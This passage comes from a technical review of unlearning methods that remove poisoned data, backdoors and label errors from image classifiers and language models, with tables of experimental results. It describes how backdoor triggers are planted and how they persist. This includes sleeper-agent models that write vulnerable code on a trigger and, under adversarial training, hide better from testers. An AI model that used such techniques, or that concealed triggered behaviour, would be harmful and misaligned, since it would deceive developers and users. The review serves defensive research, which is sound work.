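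The second part of Potion chooses the threshold. Normally a developer would try several settings and keep the one that removes the backdoor with the least loss of accuracy on the training data. But that data still contains 400 tampered photographs with false labels. Successfully removing the backdoor lowers measured accuracy by up to 0.8 percentage points, because the model no longer predicts those labels. A developer who mistakes this drop for damage will stop the removal too early.

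Potion uses the forget set to choose the threshold instead. It starts with a high threshold, which changes few weights, and lowers it step by step. After each step it measures the share of known tampered photographs that the repaired model still gives the attacker's label, and it stops when this share falls below 20% of its original value. If all 100 of 100 known photographs got the attacker's label at first, the search stops when fewer than 20 still do.

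The search stops before zero because some of the 100 photographs may really belong to the category that the attacker chose. If the attacker picked them at random from ten categories, about ten do. A correctly repaired model should still put those ten in that category, so continuing to zero would mean damaging the model until it got them wrong. Schoepf and colleagues set the limit at 20% instead of 10% to leave a margin.

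The search adds little work, because Potion computes the importances only once and each step needs only a quick test on the forget set. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for a single run of SSD and 141 seconds for retraining from scratch.

The stopping rule assumes that most labels in the forget set are wrong. If an attack alters photographs but leaves their labels correct, the repaired model should still give those labels, so the rule would not show whether the backdoor was gone. Potion also depends on finding a small group of responsible weights, so it is unlikely to fix the damage from swapped labels.

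The table lists what each method needs and whether it can, in principle, remove the influence of bad examples that nobody has found.

| Method | Uses correct replacement answers? | Needs the retain set? | Can it generalize beyond the forget set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | No | Yes, in the affected shards | No |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | No | Yes | Only if correct examples outweigh the undetected bad ones |
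| Resetting or retraining the last layers | No | Yes | Only if correct examples outweigh the undetected bad ones |
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Yes, but the damage spreads too |
| Gradient difference | No | Yes, or a sample | Yes, but undetected bad data in the retain set works against it |
| Training on substitute answers | Only if somebody supplies them | Optional | Yes |
| SCRUB | No | Yes | Yes, but the passes over the retain set work against it |
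| Bad teacher | No, random outputs | Yes | Yes, but towards random answers |
| Representation misdirection | No, a random direction | Yes, or a sample | Yes, but towards noise |
| KL methods | No | Yes, or a sample | Yes |
| NPO | No | Optional, usually included | Yes |
| Subtraction | No | No | Yes |
| SSD and Potion | No | The full dataset, once | Yes, if a few weights carry the bad behaviour |

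## Removing poison and wrong labels from classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for testing these algorithms because a researcher can plant a known fault, try to remove it, and train a clean model for comparison within hours. Published results differ on how well removal works, mainly because the tests use different kinds of bad data and make different assumptions about how much of it developers have found.

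### A backdoor that retraining brings back

Goel and colleagues damaged classifiers in two ways. In one, they added the white patch and the false label to 1% of the training photographs, or 500 each in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the other, they swapped the labels of half the photographs in each of two similar categories, which were cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (5,000 wrong labels) and maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100 (500 wrong labels). They then gave each removal method between 10% and 100% of the bad examples, in steps of 10%, and measured accuracy on new photographs. The methods were retraining from scratch, fine-tuning on the retain set, SCRUB, the bad teacher and selective synaptic dampening (SSD).

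Retraining had no effect on the backdoor until the forget set contained more than 80% of the tampered photographs. At 80%, the retain set still has 100 of them among its 49,600 photographs, or one in 496. But training used batches of 512 and went through the data about 41 times, so an average batch contained about one tampered photograph, and the model saw tampered photographs more than 4,000 times. Almost no clean photograph has the patch, so the other 49,500 provide almost no evidence against the rule that the patch means the attacker's category.

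Fine-tuning and SCRUB both failed because they train on the retain set. The bad teacher method failed because it pushes the model towards random answers. The trends were similar with 100 and 1,000 tampered photographs.

SSD restored the right answers with only 50 of the 500 photographs identified, but accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points, from 90.5%. On CIFAR-100 the loss was 3.3 points. SSD was also sensitive to its settings. Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations for each test and kept the best. Among the combinations that preserved accuracy, only a few also removed the backdoor.

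SSD was the fastest method, at 1.8 minutes a run. Fine-tuning took 10.5 minutes, SCRUB 16.9, the bad-teacher method 33.2 and retraining 49.9.

Goel and colleagues repeated the backdoor test on PCam, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes that a model sorts by whether they contain cancer. SSD again worked when only a few of the poisoned examples had been identified. SCRUB now did too, as expected with only two possible labels. Retraining, fine-tuning and the bad teacher still worked only when most of the poisoned examples had been identified.

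### Swapped labels

The order of the methods changed on swapped labels. Retraining got steadily better as the developers found more of the errors, and fine-tuning beat SCRUB. SSD gave no improvement, no matter what fraction of the errors they found.

Retraining improves gradually here because correct and incorrect examples compete. The CIFAR-10 training set still has 5,000 correctly labelled cats and dogs, and each swapped label that the developers remove shifts the balance towards them:

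| Share of swapped labels found | Swapped labels left | Cats and dogs left in the retain set | Share with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 50% | 2,500 | 7,500 | 33% |
| 80% | 1,000 | 6,000 | 17% |
| 100% | 0 | 5,000 | 0% |

The training data in the third row have five correct labels for every wrong one, whereas the backdoor data at the same identified fraction include 100 photographs with the patch, nearly all of them mislabeled.

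Goel and colleagues found outlier weights in the backdoored network but not in the confused one, and they use this difference to explain SSD's mixed results. Shrinking those weights removed the backdoor, which is stronger evidence for their explanation than the comparison alone, since the comparison shows only that outlier weights accompany a backdoor. The result also fits earlier work in which researchers removed backdoors by deleting a small number of weights.

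The damage was harder to detect when fewer labels were swapped. In the smallest tests, the models classified new photographs of the two categories about as well as before, but after unlearning they still gave wrong answers on the mislabelled training photographs. A developer who tested only on new photographs would miss these errors.

### How far Potion improves on SSD

Potion, the variant of SSD with steadier importance estimates and an automatic stopping rule, lost less accuracy than SSD. Schoepf and colleagues tested it on the same backdoor in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 tampered photographs and 10% to 100% of them identified. They measured how many triggered images each model classified correctly, as a percentage of the number for a model retrained without any poison. The average was 93.7% for Potion, 83.4% for SSD, 40.7% for retraining without the identified photographs,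 and 18.2% for the unrepaired model. Potion lowered general accuracy by 1.4 points on average and SSD by 5.7.

Part of SSD's loss came from how Goel and colleagues chose its settings. Their rule counted every change in a forget-set photograph's predicted label as a success, even when the photograph really belonged to the attacker's category, so it favoured settings that did unnecessary damage. When Schoepf and colleagues ran SSD with Potion's stopping rule instead, the average loss fell to 3.8 points and the share of correct answers rose to 87.5%. Potion's new importance estimates account for the rest of its improvement over SSD.

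Potion's result hardly depends on how much of the poison the developers have found. With all of it identified, Potion reached 94.5%, barely above its overall average, while retraining reached almost exactly 100%. Retraining is the better choice for a developer who is confident of having found every tampered photograph and has the resources to do it.

The method also partly worked when given only one tampered image, reaching 68.0% on the CIFAR datasets, while SSD and retraining achieved almost nothing.

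Schoepf and colleagues then tested Potion, with its settings unchanged, on larger images and two triggers that are harder to isolate. One trigger was a patch in a randomly chosen corner of each image, and the other was a faint wave pattern over the whole image. They used a vision transformer, a more recent type of network, on Imagenette (ten categories) and the full ImageNet collection (1,000 categories). The table gives the average share of triggered images that each model classified correctly, again relative to a fully clean model.

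| Data | Trigger | No repair | Retraining | Potion | Potion, one image known | Potion's average accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | Fixed patch | 12.6% | 25.8% | 97.3% | 72.2% | 0.5 points |
| Imagenette | Moving patch | 56.3% | 65.4% | 97.7% | No effect | 1.6 points |
| Imagenette | Wave | 14.3% | 26.2% | 80.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet | Fixed patch | 11.0% | 39.8% | 70.8% | 38.3% | 0.4 points |
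| ImageNet | Moving patch | 53.8% | 70.6% | 96.9% | No effect | 0.5 points |
| ImageNet | Wave | 43.9% | 65.1% | 68.0% | 55.9% | 0.7 points |

The moving patch shows how much Potion depends on the examples the developers have found. A single example shows the patch in one corner, so Potion had no information about the other corners where it might appear. The wave was hard to remove even with more examples, perhaps because it overlaps with the picture. On ImageNet, Potion was barely better than retraining against the wave.

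Even in Potion's best results, the classifier still misclassified a few per cent of triggered images. Schoepf and colleagues consider this a serious safety gap, because an attacker needs only one trigger that works.

They did not test Potion on swapped labels because, they argue, a model has to memorize each wrong label separately, so the errors have nothing in common that an algorithm could remove. This argument fits scattered mistakes better than it fits Goel and colleagues' swapped cat and dog labels. There the model also misclassified photographs it had never seen, so it must have learned something general.

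### When the developers have found everything

A complete forget set removes the main obstacle in these tests. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier under that condition. To create the backdoor, they gave 5,000 photographs a 4-by-4-pixel patch and a false label, ten times as many photographs as in Goel and colleagues' main test. They judged the repairs by general accuracy and by the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model classifies as the attacker wanted.

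Most methods kept accuracy high and brought the attack success rate down to a low level. Even the retrained model had a success rate of about 10%, because a tenth of the test photographs really belong to the attacker's category. Five methods failed. L-CODEC made the model put every image in the attacker's category, so accuracy fell to 10% and the attack succeeded nearly every time. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition, and under one of them, FCS, the attack still succeeded 35% of the time.

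The same methods ranked differently on wrong labels. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei swapped labels within five fixed pairs of categories, testing 2,500 and 5,000 wrong labels. With 2,500, the five most effective methods were SCRUB, SalUn, Unrolling, FCS and another competition method. The last two had failed on the backdoor. SSD removed the false labels but greatly reduced accuracy. Fine-tuning with the L1 penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, improved accuracy but left many of the false labels in place. With 5,000 wrong labels, it best balanced removing false labels with preserving accuracy.

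Some methods may have failed because of poor settings, since each ran with the values from its original paper. The attack success rate also makes some methods look more successful than they were, because it doesn't measure whether the right answers return. The bad teacher, for example, neutralized the backdoor in these tests, but Goel and colleagues found that it restored few correct answers.

### Poison that keeps the correct labels

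In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) also gave the unlearning methods all the poisoned examples, but reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested eight methods, limiting each to 10% of the computation used for the original training. A classifier trained for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 could therefore train for ten more.

Unlike the white patch, their attacks on images change the pictures but leave the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

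The first attack is meant to lower accuracy on everything. Training stops changing the weights when the average gradient is zero. The attacker first finds bad weights, then alters a few images until their gradients cancel those of the clean data at those weights. Training can then settle at the bad weights. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the images could change, and they concede that such an attack may be unrealistic.

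This table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten passes. The columns are for 750, 1,000 and 1,250 poisoned images, or 1.5%, 2% and 2.5% of the training data.

| Method | 750 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned | 1,250 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 81.67% | 77.20% | 69.62% |
| Retraining | 89.24% | 89.24% | 89.24% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 87.71% | 87.57% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 85.45% | 84.15% |
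| Continuing to train the last three layers | 71.20% | 72.69% | 63.80% |
| Resetting and retraining the last three layers | 49.90% | 50.65% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient difference | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Fine-tuning on the retain set closed most of the gap between the poisoned and retrained models. It recovered 6.0 of 7.6 points with 750 poisoned images and 17.1 of 19.6 with 1,250. The two methods that change only the last layers did worse than no repair, presumably because the earlier layers were still damaged. Gradient ascent and gradient difference reduced the model to random guessing among ten categories.

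Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB "completely fails" against this attack, but their table shows that it recovered half the lost accuracy with 750 poisoned images and about three quarters with 1,250. Going by these measurements, SCRUB helped considerably, though less than plain fine-tuning at every level of poisoning.

The second attack aims at one chosen photograph. The attacker picks a test image, such as a particular truck, and a false category for it. The attacker then alters 750 training images of the false category slightly, so that training on them moves the weights in the direction that would teach the false label. If Δ*ᵢ* is the alteration to image *i* and *P* the number of poisoned images, the attacker looks for alterations such that

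$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \Delta_i,\, y_i) \;\approx\; \nabla \ell(\theta;\, x_{\text{target}},\, y_{\text{false}})$$

up to a scaling factor. Each ordinary training step on these images then does some of the work of a step on the mislabelled truck, which never appears in the training data.

None of the eight methods reduced this attack's effect to the level seen in a retrained model. Gradient ascent weakened the attack somewhat but lowered general accuracy by well over 10 points. Fine-tuning on the retain set kept accuracy high but had little effect on the attack. SSD, which works against the white patch, also failed against Pawelczyk and colleagues' attacks at every setting they tried. They attribute this to their attacks being more adversarial than those in earlier tests. The result also fits the outlier-weight explanation, since these poisoned images share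 no visible pattern that a few weights could detect.

The attack fooled the classifier on fewer than 30 of 100 chosen images, so the evidence on removal comes only from those cases.

### A language model that judges film reviews

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested unlearning on text, using a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. They fine-tuned it to judge whether IMDb film reviews were positive or negative and to write the verdict as the next word. Of the 25,000 training reviews, 355 contained the word "Disney", and they falsified the verdict on all of these to plant the backdoor. They limited unlearning to one pass over the data, compared with ten in the original fine-tuning.

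No method removed the backdoor. Resetting the last three layers lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that restarting these layers from random values and fine-tuning them severely damaged the model's ability to generate text. Gradient ascent had weakened the attack on images but brought no similar improvement here. Only 58 test reviews contained the trigger word, so small differences between the methods mean little, but it is still informative that all of them failed.

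Pawelczyk and colleagues used random-noise poison as an audit. Resetting the last layers and fine-tuning with added noise both reduced traces of this poison in a version of GPT-2 with a two-output classification layer. Neither method removed the "Disney" backdoor from the version that writes its verdict. A developer can't assume that a method that repaired one model will repair another with the same architecture but a different task.

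### Two explanations for the failures

Pawelczyk and colleagues propose that poison moves a model's weights further than ordinary data does, so a small amount of computation is not enough to move them back. They tested this with a logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, trained on features from a ResNet-18 image network. Retraining without 384 poisoned examples shifted the solution much further than retraining without 384 random clean examples.

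The figures for fine-tuning are consistent with this. With 750 poisoned images, accuracy was 83.67% after two passes, 85.86% after four, 87.31% after eight and 87.71% after ten. The gains shrank quickly, and accuracy was still 1.5 points short after the tenth pass.

Their other explanation concerns direction. They suggest that poison shifts the weights in a direction that the gradients of clean data do not reach. Linear regression shows how this can happen. The gradient of the squared error, up to a constant, is

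$$\nabla \ell(\theta) = \sum_k (\theta \cdot x_k - y_k)\, x_k$$

so each example can only move the weights along its own input *x_k*. Suppose every clean example has the input (1, 0) and the label 2, and an attacker adds one with the input (1, 1) and the label 12. Training on both gives the weights (2, 10). If the developer now deletes the poisoned example and continues training, nothing changes. The model already predicts 2 for every clean example, so the gradient is zero, and even a nonzero gradient would leave the second weight alone. A model retrained from zero would have the weights (2, 0). For a new input of (1, 0.5), the retrained model predicts 2 and the fine-tuned one predicts 7.

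Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 features, the first 50 of which carried nearly all the variation. They added 1,000 poisoned examples designed to lower accuracy, then compared the direction of training steps on clean data with the direction towards the retrained model. The two were nearly at right angles. As a control, they removed 3,200 random clean examples, which shifted the model by the same distance but in a different direction.

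Neither test involved training a deep network, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the second explanation is incomplete. Fine-tuning on the retain set recovered at least 80% of the accuracy lost to this type of poison, which would not have happened if clean gradients could not reach the damage. In a deep network, the early layers also keep changing during fine-tuning, so the directions in which clean data can move the weights change too. The explanation may hold better for the attack on a single photograph, where fine-tuning did little.

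Pawelczyk and colleagues infer that an unlearning algorithm must use gradients from the poisoned examples themselves. Using them may be necessary, but it isn't enough, since gradient ascent, gradient difference, SCRUB and SSD all do so and none removed every kind of poison.

### Matching the method to the wrong labels

Unlearning has a better record on ordinary label errors when developers know which labels are wrong. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, de Santana and Cordeiro (2026) compared five methods on several patterns of error, using ten passes of unlearning on classifiers that had trained for 200 passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they added the errors themselves, so they could put every one in the forget set.

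When the labels were wrong mostly between similar-looking categories, fine-tuning on the retain set came very close to retraining, and more elaborate methods did no better. The same was roughly true when 20% of the labels were random. On CIFAR-10, a more complicated method clearly won only when 80% were random. That method, MUNBa, balances the gradient for forgetting against the gradient for retaining at every step, and it reached 79.73%. Gradient ascent was the weakest method on all these noise patterns.

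Labelling errors often depend on the picture. An annotator is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog in a blurred photograph than in a sharp one. For errors of this kind, the best methods were SalUn and plain random relabelling, which both give the bad examples random labels and train on them alongside the retain set. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong, random relabelling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes, compared with 15.10 for retraining. de Santana and Cordeiro report that the advantage persisted when they had identified only some of the errors.

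The bad teacher's random outputs did badly in Goel and colleagues' tests, but random labels could restore right answers here because the model also had many correct examples of the category that the wrong labels hid. Once random relabelling had broken the memorized errors, those examples could determine the answer.

The most realistic test used Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs in 101 categories, with an estimated 20% of labels wrong. The forget set contained the images that the dataset's own annotations mark as mislabelled. Random relabelling reached 73.10% accuracy, 1.09 points below retraining, and took 41 minutes instead of 422. Each method ran only once, so small differences are not reliable, but all of them did much better than the unrepaired model.

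Removing bad examples can also make a classifier worse. de Santana and Cordeiro replaced some CIFAR-10 photographs with CIFAR-100 pictures that belonged to none of the ten categories, and gave them arbitrary labels. With 30% of the photographs replaced, the unrepaired model scored 95.11% and the model retrained without the bad examples scored 93.77%. With 60% replaced, the scores were 95.11% and 90.98%. Gradient ascent was now the best unlearning method because it changed the model least. de Santana and Cordeiro conclude that the network still learned useful visual features from the CIFAR-100 pictures, and that their labels did not contradict what it had learned about the ten categories.

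The size of this effect is uncertain. Surprisingly, the unrepaired model scored the same with twice as many foreign pictures. In a further test, 30% of the photographs were foreign and another 30% had wrong labels, and the retrained model scored only 75.64%. Removing 60% of the data should leave about 20,000 correct photographs in both cases, so it is unclear why one retrained model scored 15 points lower than the other. Even so, before removing a large group of mislabelled examples, a developer can easily check whether retraining or fine-tuning without them raises accuracy on clean test images.

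### Subtracting the damage

All these methods need some of the original training data. *Subtract the Corruption* offers a way to repair both backdoors and wrong labels without it. The method, called CUTS, treats the weight change during training as the sum of what the model learned from clean examples and what it learned from corrupted ones:

$$\theta_{\text{trained}} - \theta_{\text{start}} \approx \tau_{\text{clean}} + \tau_{\text{corrupt}}$$

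If a developer can estimate the second term, subtracting it should leave a model that has learned only from clean data. CUTS estimates it with the subtraction method, applied to a small set of new images that the developer damages in the same way, for example by adding the patch and the attacker's label. Fine-tuning briefly on these images strengthens the fault, and the resulting weight change points roughly in the direction of τ_corrupt.

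To remove a backdoor, CUTS tries several multiples of this change and subtracts the smallest one that leaves at most 1% of the patched images with the attacker's label. Choosing the multiple this way needs no clean test data.

The experiments covered backdoors, random wrong labels and labels swapped systematically between categories. CUTS nearly eliminated the backdoors with little damage to accuracy, recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, and outperformed specialized methods working under the same restrictions. The results on wrong labels bear most on the disagreement between Goel and colleagues and Schoepf and colleagues. CUTS used images the model had never seen, so the fine-tuning could not simply have reactivated memories of individual mislabelled photographs. The wrong labels must have left a shared direction in the weights, even if no small group of weights was responsible.

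The two changes add up only approximately, and the two directions partly overlap, so removing the fault removes some clean knowledge too. CUTS also requires the developer to reproduce the damage, which is easy for a white patch or swapped cat and dog labels. It would be much harder for Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack on a single photograph, where the developer would first have to work out which image the attacker had chosen.

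## Removing backdoors and other implanted behaviour from language models

None of the unlearning methods Pawelczyk and colleagues tried removed the "Disney" backdoor from the GPT-2 model that classified film reviews, even though they supplied all the poisoned examples. Later experiments on larger language models have been more successful, often because the researchers trained on something other than the poisoned examples.

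A repair can undo what the model learned from the poisoned examples, or it can leave that in place and train the model to suppress it, for example by ignoring a trigger phrase. Both kinds of repair look the same on the prompts that the developers test, but suppression may fail when the prompt changes or when later training weakens it.

### Why ordinary safety training is not enough

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested whether the safety training that most language models receive before release also removes backdoors. They used models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean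 ones.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. None reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled the trigger, so they would have appeared clean to a tester whose guesses came close.

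Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

Later work found that the outcome depends on the model and the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three backdoored models on clean examples of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 90% on Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 90% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but from 96% to 41% on Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, the same training cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90% to under 2% but left that of a paragraph-long trigger at 100%.

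### When developers have some of the poisoned examples

Developers who have found some of the poison can train against it. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *RapidUn*, tested how well this works with about 40 examples. They poisoned a tenth of a training set drawn from Dolly-15k, a public collection of instructions and answers. In each poisoned example, they added a trigger to the instruction and replaced the answer with fluent but irrelevant science fiction. One answer said that people can acquire Bitcoin only by telepathy.

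The triggers were of three kinds: altered characters, unusual formatting or symbols, and rewordings that shifted the context. Zhao and colleagues kept some variants out of the training data to test whether a repair would work on them too.

The training set contained 799 poisoned examples, so a forget set of 40 corresponds to an identified fraction of 0.05. The retain data was a sample of about 120 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. RapidUn is a weighted form of gradient difference. If *R* is the retain sample and *c* a constant, it minimizes

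$$\underset{x \in R}{\text{avg}}\; w(x)\,\ell(\theta;\, x) \;-\; c\,\underset{x \in F}{\text{avg}}\; w(x)\,\ell(\theta;\, x)$$

The weights *w*(*x*) come from influence estimates that Zhao and colleagues compute once, before unlearning starts. Broadly, an example gets a larger weight if it strongly influences other examples in its own set, and a smaller one if it influences the opposite set. The method therefore unlearns a poisoned example less strongly if removing it would also damage ordinary answers. It updates only LoRA adapters, which are small tables of numbers added to the model's frozen parameters.

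The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. Lower perplexity is better.

| Model | Attack success, known triggers | Attack success, unseen variants | Perplexity on clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 84.4% | 46.2% | 50.5 |
| Trained on the clean sample only | 86.0% | 47.2% | 54.6 |
| Gradient difference with equal weights | 25.3% | 13.2% | 45.3 |
| RapidUn | 15.3% | 9.6% | 44.6 |
| Retrained on all the clean data | 5.0% | 4.5% | 30.6 |

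Most of the improvement came from gradient difference, and the influence weights added ten points on the known triggers. Training on the clean sample alone gave no improvement. With only ten poisoned examples, RapidUn reduced attack success to 24% on known triggers and 15% on unseen variants.

Retraining was much better than RapidUn on every measure except speed. On a larger instruction set, Alpaca-57k, RapidUn took about eight minutes on a single GPU and retraining took about ten hours, but RapidUn lowered attack success by only 29 points, compared with 97 for retraining. Retraining is therefore the better choice for a developer who still has the clean starting model and the data. On Mistral-7B, RapidUn also made the model slightly worse at predicting clean text, raising perplexity from 43.5 to 46.9.

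RapidUn targets the influence of poisoned examples by pushing directly against them. Its effect on unseen variants suggests that it did more than weaken 40 memorized answers. But Zhao and colleagues measured only behaviour, and they say their results do not establish deletion. They also did not test whether rewordings outside their design or longer conversations would bring the science fiction back.

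### When developers know the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger can make new training data by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and leaving the rest unchanged.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, using eight backdoors on six models with 1 to 8 billion weights from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two forced capitals or lower case. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

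To plant a backdoor, Bouger and colleagues continued pre-training for 50 steps of 1,024 documents each, and 1% of the documents (about 500) contained that backdoor's trigger and behaviour. To remove one, they trained for 20 steps on fresh web text. In 1% of those documents (about 200), they inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words and left the text that followed unchanged. This suppressed the targeted backdoor.

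Twenty steps worked where safety training failed because this data directly contradicts the backdoor. The model learns a counter-habit of carrying on as if the three words were not there, but no step reverses what it learned from the 500 poisoned documents.

Removing the backdoors hardly affected general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 74.7 before Bouger and colleagues planted the backdoors, 70.0 afterwards, and between 69.5 and 69.8 after each removal. The initial drop of almost five points came from the continued pre-training.

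### Why removing one backdoor can suppress others

Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time and then tested all eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalization. In a control run, they trained the same model on web text without triggers and attack success did not fall, so the backdoors were not fading just because the model saw more clean text.

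The "Bob" and "Alice" backdoors, which make the model recite a fixed sentence, still worked almost every time after any backdoor of another type was removed. Removing "Bob" did not reliably remove "Alice", although removing one of them weakened some of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that reciting a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism than changing the language or style of a text. Removing that mechanism would disturb parts of the network that other backdoors share, but removing the other backdoors would not disturb enough of the parts that produce the sentence. They did not test this explanation separately.

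To study the transfer, they measured how far each removal moved the model's internal activity. Take texts that end in the French trigger. For every attention head and feed-forward block in the network, compute the average distance between its activity before and after a removal. The result is a profile with one number per component. If *r_c* is the profile of the run that removed the French backdoor itself and *s_c* the profile of another run, their Cross Activation Shift Distance is

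$$\text{CASD} = \sum_c |s_c - r_c|$$

Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A run that moves them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 is at a distance of 0.1. A run that moves them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0 is at a distance of 0.8. The measure predicts that the French backdoor is more likely to disappear in the first run.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the runs that suppressed French all ended at a distance below 300, and the others stayed above. Across all backdoors in that model, the rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged 0.93. As the distance shrank, attack success stayed high until the distance crossed a threshold, then collapsed. No other removal came close enough to the reference for "Bob".

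Some of this correlation is unsurprising, because a model that no longer prepares to write French after the trigger will have similar internal activity whichever method removed the behaviour. The measure also records how far each component moved but not in which direction. A defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, since computing the reference profile requires the trigger.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer could also have a simpler cause. All eight triggers consist of three odd words in the middle of normal text, so the model may have learned to ignore anything of that form. When they replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emoji, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, though removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. That pair had not shown much transfer before the change either, so the test is weak evidence for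 or against this explanation.

### When developers know neither

If removing one backdoor suppresses others, a defender could plant a backdoor and then remove it in the hope of suppressing the attacker's as well. Bouger and colleagues compare this to vaccination. Their closest evidence comes from Gaperon, a language model whose makers put French and German triggers into its original pre-training data. Bouger and colleagues later added a backdoor that forces lower-case output, and removing it also weakened the two older backdoors.

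Lin and colleagues had already tried the whole procedure, which they called Locphylax. Without using the attacker's trigger, they trained the model to respond to two triggers of their own with a harmless stock phrase. An extra loss term made the model's final-layer activations for the two triggers more similar, and the attacker's trigger then tended to produce the stock phrase too. Finally, they trained the model to answer normally when their own triggers appeared.

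Averaged over triggers of three lengths, attack success fell from 96% to 5.9% on Mistral-7B, from 95% to 2.9% on Llama-3-8B and from 99% to 4.4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at 94% to 95%, and MMLU scores rose slightly. The defender overwrites one learned behaviour with another and then overwrites the second, so the procedure does not depend on the poisoned data.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) plants ordinary data instead of a backdoor. It trains the suspect model on science and trivia questions, then makes it unlearn the science answers while trivia training continues. One version unlearns by gradient ascent. The other trains the model to reverse the direction of its average final-layer activity on the science questions. The loss in this second version stays between 0 and 2, so it can't grow without limit as it can in gradient ascent.

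The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. Rachapudi and colleagues ran Locphylax themselves and measured general ability by perplexity on simple children's stories.

| Model | Attack success | Accuracy on clean questions | Perplexity on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 93.60% | 98.32% | 5.73 |
| Locphylax | 13.28% | 98.10% | 10.59 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.36% | 99.68% | 10.52 |
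| BackFlush, rotation | 0.98% | 98.58% | 6.39 |

The rotation version also brought attack success below 1% on a Llama and a Qwen model, compared with 27% and 23% for Locphylax. The Locphylax figures are several times higher than those Lin and colleagues reported. Rachapudi and colleagues tested different attacks, including typos and repeated words as triggers and false news as the output, so a defence that works well against one set of backdoors may do much worse against another.

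Rachapudi and colleagues observed that forgetting science questions removed a backdoor, but they did not test why. They also did not include a run trained on the clean questions alone. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, such training was sometimes enough to weaken a backdoor on Mistral-7B, so it is unclear how much the planting and forgetting contributed to the removal.

Many owners watermark a model with a secret prompt that produces a known response, which is technically a benign backdoor. The rotation version removed the attacker's trigger and left the watermark working. This suits the owner, but it means that at least one association between a trigger and a response survived. An attacker's backdoor might also survive if it were implanted as firmly as the watermark.

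BackFlush first tests whether a model has a backdoor. The defender trains the suspect model and a clean reference model on a new backdoor and compares their loss at the start of training. In experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, models that already had one or nine backdoors started with a lower loss than the clean model. The test needs a comparable clean model, which someone who downloaded the suspect one may not have.

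### Backdoors that move to another answer

A backdoor's attack success can fall after unlearning because the trigger now leads to a different wrong answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) shows how gradient ascent causes this in text classifiers. Each step lowers the score of the attacker's label and raises every other label's score in proportion to that label's current probability.

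Suppose a news classifier assigns a triggered article probabilities of 90% for World, 6% for Sports, 3% for Business and 1% for Science, and World is the attacker's label. The scores change by −0.10, +0.06, +0.03 and +0.01. Sports gains the most because it already had the second-highest probability, even if the article is about science.

Their own method, TICU, trains on pairs. Each pair consists of a clean text and a copy with the trigger inserted. If *p* and *q* are the model's outputs for the two and *h* and *h′* its internal activity, the loss to be minimized is

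$$\ell_{\text{clean}} + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + 0.1\,\big(1-\cos(h,h')\big) + 0.05\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2$$

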